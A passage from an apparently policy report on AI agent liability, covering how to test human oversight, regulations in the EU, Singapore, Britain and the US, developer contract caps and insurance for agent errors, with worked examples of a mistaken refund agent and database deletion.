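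An organisation can test a supervisor's authority with a drill in which the supervisor stops the system without warning anyone, and the organisation measures how long it takes and how many people have to agree. Passi and Singh recommend specifying in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords, inspect its records or demand that it redo the work. The drill would show whether those powers exist in practice. It should also check how the supervisor is treated afterwards, because a supervisor who is reprimanded for a false alarm may not stop the system again.

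Records of overrides can reveal that oversight is failing, even if nobody has planted errors to test the supervisors. If a developer declares 98% accuracy, a deployer should expect about 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. If its supervisors overrode only 30 of those decisions, they caught about 15% of the errors at most. The system's accuracy may be different on the deployer's own cases, so somebody should also carefully check a random sample of decisions.

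The AI Act doesn't expressly require any of these measurements, but regulators could argue that a company needs them to show that people can oversee a system "effectively". The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could explain what counts as evidence. The postponement gives it time to issue them before the duties begin.

### Singapore, Britain and the United States

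Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting the tools and data each agent can access, and choosing points at which a person must approve the agent's actions, especially irreversible ones. It warns about automation bias and advises organisations to audit whether their human oversight works. Unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, it covers refund agents and coding agents. But it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless it also breaks a law.

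Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, senior managers at British financial firms have written statements of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager personally, but only if they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers keep this responsibility when the firm uses an AI agent.

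In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. A move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulator found that Abarca hadn't obtained enough assurance that the bank's supplier was ready. The bank paid £48.65 million in fines.

A senior manager is much less likely than a reviewer to become a moral crumple zone, because the manager can hire more reviewers, buy a recovery system or reduce an agent's permissions. The threat of a personal penalty also gives the manager a reason to ask for evidence beforehand. But naming a responsible manager doesn't reveal the catch rate, and the manager may satisfy the regulator by documenting meetings about an agent that nobody has tested.

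In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, applies to companies that build AI or supply AI chips. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work without a common standard. Outside auditors can find problems that an internal team misses or plays down. But the commitments don't cover a deployer that gives one of these companies' models too much access to the deployer's own accounts.

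| Rule | What it fixes | Evidence that would reveal failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A process, with declared accuracy | A low catch rate on planted errors, or far fewer overrides than expected errors |
| EU data protection right | A process for individual decisions | Reviewers who almost never change contested decisions, even when independent checks find errors |
| Singapore's framework | A process | Irreversible actions that ran without approval, or an audit that found poor checking |
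| British senior managers' rules | A named person | A manager who knew of a weakness, or never asked for test results, and took no reasonable steps |
| White House Accord | A process, with teams and auditors | Weaknesses that auditors find and companies leave in place, or serious incidents that audits should have prevented |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate or a minimum catch rate, although many countries hold airport screeners to a standard for detecting fictitious weapons. A common standard is easier to set for screeners because a gun looks much the same on an X-ray at any airport, while a hiring agent and a payment agent fail in different ways. A regulator could instead require each deployer to measure its own catch rate, explain how it chose the planted errors and report the result under a senior manager's name. If the reviewers were missing most of the errors, that manager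 would then find it hard to claim ignorance.

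## Contracts and insurance

A court may find a developer responsible for an agent's mistake, but the developer's contract with the deployer usually limits what the developer has to pay. The deployer bears the rest unless an insurer has agreed to cover it.

### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar business terms. The table draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in November 2026, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November.

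| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None: the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation |
| Most the developer will pay | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Customer's duty to check | Evaluate outputs, with human review where appropriate | Evaluate outputs and oversee agents |
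| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

OpenAI's agreement may have changed since May 2025, but ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, still reported a 12-month cap in May 2026. Anthropic's cap extends to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. For beta products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 if the customer's fees exceeded that. Both companies also refuse to pay for most indirect losses. Anthropic counts lost data among these, so a customer whose agent deletes a database might not recover even the capped amount.

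An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost if an outsider sues. An AI developer will normally pay if a photographer sues a customer because the AI's picture copied her work, but it doesn't promise to cover the loss if the customer's AI agent sends $2,000 to the wrong account.

OpenAI's November terms explicitly cover agents. The user decides what access and instructions an agent gets, must supervise it in a way that suits the task, and is responsible for everything it does, including its payments. The terms make no exception for an agent that ignores a clear limit.

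A cap binds only the companies that signed the contract, so a shopper whom an agent wrongly listed on a fraud register could still sue the developer for her whole loss. But under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a business that builds its own application on OpenAI's models must cover any claim against OpenAI related to that application, and the cap doesn't limit this duty. The developer might therefore be legally required to pay the shopper, but the deployer would then have to reimburse the developer under the contract.

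### A $400,000 mistake

Suppose a company rents a refund agent from a software vendor for $60,000 a year, under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at that amount. An update makes the agent misread the return deadline, and the company loses $400,000 because the agent pays $200 each to 2,000 customers who had no right to a refund. Even if the company proves that the vendor was careless, the vendor owes at most $60,000, and the company bears the other $340,000. If the fault was in the underlying model, the vendor can try to recover its $60,000 from the model's developer, but their contract probably has a cap too.

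The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent the error. If there is a 10% chance of such an update each year, a test that would always catch it prevents an average loss of $40,000 a year. At a cost of $15,000 a year, the test is worthwhile overall, but it saves the vendor only $6,000. The vendor also has less reason to withdraw a bad update quickly, because it owes nothing for wrong refunds after the first 300.

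A vendor with many customers has a stronger incentive to test. If the same update goes to 100 companies of this size, the vendor's expected liability is $600,000 a year, so it will pay $15,000 for the test. It would still refuse to spend $1 million on a measure that saved its customers $4 million, and it would give too little attention to faults that affect only one customer. The fear of losing customers might partly make up for these weak incentives.

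Caps are defensible because a vendor that accepted full liability would have to charge this customer at least $34,000 a year more, and the customer may prefer to carry the risk itself. A cap also leaves the customer with a reason to reduce the loss, which it can do by, for instance, setting an alarm for a sudden jump in payments.

That defence is stronger if customers have a choice of terms, but they don't seem to have much. ConductAtlas quotes 12-month caps from Cohere, another AI developer, and from Synthesia, which sells video software to businesses. According to State of AI, a secondary source, TermScout and Stanford's CodeX found in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability.

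### Why insurers find agents hard to price

The company could look for an insurer to cover the $340,000 loss, but the insurer would have to estimate how often such losses happen. Carrier Management (2026) notes in a Reuters report on cyber insurers that there are few past claims to learn from. If an insurer had covered 200 companies for a year without a claim, the true risk could still plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.5% a year, which puts the fair premium for a $340,000 loss between a few dollars and about $5,100. By the time the insurer has better figures, its customers may have switched to a different model.

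After a loss, the insurer may struggle to find out what happened. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Li writes that agents leave a limited audit trail and don't always behave the same way twice.

The biggest problem is that one fault can affect many customers at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $340,000 in a year, should expect to pay $3.4 million a year.

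| | Most years | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated faults | 4 to 16 claims, up to $5.4 million | Slightly more |
| One fault shared by all customers | No claims | 1,000 claims, $340 million |

The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs access to $340 million or it will fail in the year its customers need it. The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank run by insurers, lists very large maximum losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI, along with high average losses and customers who know more about their risks than the insurer does. A shared fault can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy. Global Reinsurance reports that the Swiss Re Institute has warned about this and about firms' reliance on a few AI providers.

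### Gaps in ordinary policies

Most business insurance policies were written without AI agents in mind. Insurers call such cover "silent" because it neither includes nor excludes the risk. According to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), silent wording could lead to disputes over claims.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 ISO, the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures people or damages their property. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from separate coverage for a company's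 products and finished work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any trained model that can create text or code, so it would apply to most of today's agents.

These exclusions don't affect the refund company's $340,000, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover money that a business pays out by mistake. They matter more to a company whose agent gives a customer dangerous advice or controls machinery. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley affects more office work, because it removes cover for professional errors and claims against directors when they involve any use of AI.

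Nobody knows yet how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. In July 2026 a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms couldn't give a number, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells a policy covering the excluded risks.

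Carrier Management reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. But a cyber policy usually pays only after a security event, such as a break-in. If an AI agent makes a bad payment using access its owner gave it, the payment may not count as a security event, because no attacker or stolen password was involved.

Some insurers may also limit how much they pay. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, describes draft policy changes from QBE and Beazley that would cap payouts for certain AI losses at about 10% of the policy's value. Under a $1 million policy with that cap, the refund company would recover at most $100,000 and still bear $240,000 of its loss. Beazley said it hadn't added the changes to any active policy, and QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks.

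### Specialist policies

Companies can now buy insurance written for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and several startups as sellers, with coverage limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Policies differ in the losses they cover. Testudo's policy covers claims by outsiders, so it wouldn't reimburse a company for its own mistaken refunds. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, for small and medium-sized American businesses, that covers both outsiders' claims and a business's own losses. In one of Cowbell's examples, which is close to the refund case, an agent misreads which invoices have been approved and pays invoices without a person's sign-off, including some duplicates and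 cancelled orders.

But the refund company's agent had permission to pay small refunds by itself. According to Bacudo, the policy may cover direct transaction losses linked to manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. A wrong refund within the agent's limits is an inaccurate output, but it involves no manipulation or unapproved action, so the company would have to show that a control had failed. A deployer that gives its agent more freedom could therefore find it harder to claim for the agent's mistakes, and should ask the insurer about this before buying.

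Insurers differ in how closely they examine their customers' use of AI. Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI, what the AI is authorized to do, and which controls apply. Testudo promised not to require invasive audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but leaves it with less information about how customers supervise their AI. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor a company's agents itself, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

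### Whether premiums could reward good oversight

Lower premiums for good oversight would give deployers a reason to invest in it before anything went wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that premiums should depend on how much authority an agent has, which systems it can change, and what approvals it needs. The same model poses a much larger risk when it makes payments than when it drafts letters.

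In a hypothetical example, four companies use the same agent. At each company, there is a 5% chance per year that the agent will issue a command to delete a live database. If nobody stops the command, the company loses the same amount as in the earlier deletion example, which is $500,000 if the data can't be recovered or $5,000 for a short outage if it is.

| Company's protection | Expected yearly loss |
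|---|---|
| None | $25,000 |
| Approval prompts that stop 14% of bad commands | $21,500 |
| A reviewer who stops half | $12,500 |
| A recovery system that works 95% of the time | About $1,500 |

An insurer that knew only the agent's error rate would have to charge all four companies the same premium, about $15,100 each before its own costs. The company with the recovery system would pay ten times its expected loss and would probably drop the insurance. The average expected loss among the other three is about $19,700, so the premium would have to rise, and the company with the good reviewer might leave next. Economists call this adverse selection. It usually drives out fewer companies than in this example, because companies will pay something extra for certainty.

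If the insurer could see what protection each company had, it could offer the unprotected company a discount of about $23,500 for installing the recovery system. The system costs $2,000 a year, so the discount would easily cover it.

The insurer also has to measure how well each safeguard stops dangerous actions. The 14% in the table is roughly the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. An insurer that assumed approval prompts worked as well as the careful reviewer would charge $12,500 for a risk that costs it $21,500, and would encourage companies to buy the weaker protection.

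Permissions and backups are the easiest protections for an insurer to reward, because software can check what an agent has access to and whether a backup restores properly. The software can keep checking after the policy starts, when the insured company has less reason to maintain its safeguards. Catch rates are harder to reward because the insurer would need results from planted errors, and a customer that planted its own could choose easy ones. An insurer could afford to plant the errors itself for a customer that pays $200,000 a year, but not for one that pays $300.

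Insurers have improved safety before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and the paper attributes much of the drop to design changes that the ratings prompted. This example supports the use of public ratings more than insurance discounts. Ratings of AI agents may also go out of date sooner, because a developer can replace an agent's model within months, while a car stays much the same for years after its crash test.

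Premiums paid by deployers don't directly fix the vendor's incentives either. After paying the refund company's $340,000, an insurer can usually sue the vendor in the company's place, but it has only the company's rights, so the cap still applies. Unlike any single customer, though, the insurer sees claims from many customers. If it charged more to insure companies that used a careless vendor's agent, the vendor would lose sales, and the cap wouldn't limit that loss.
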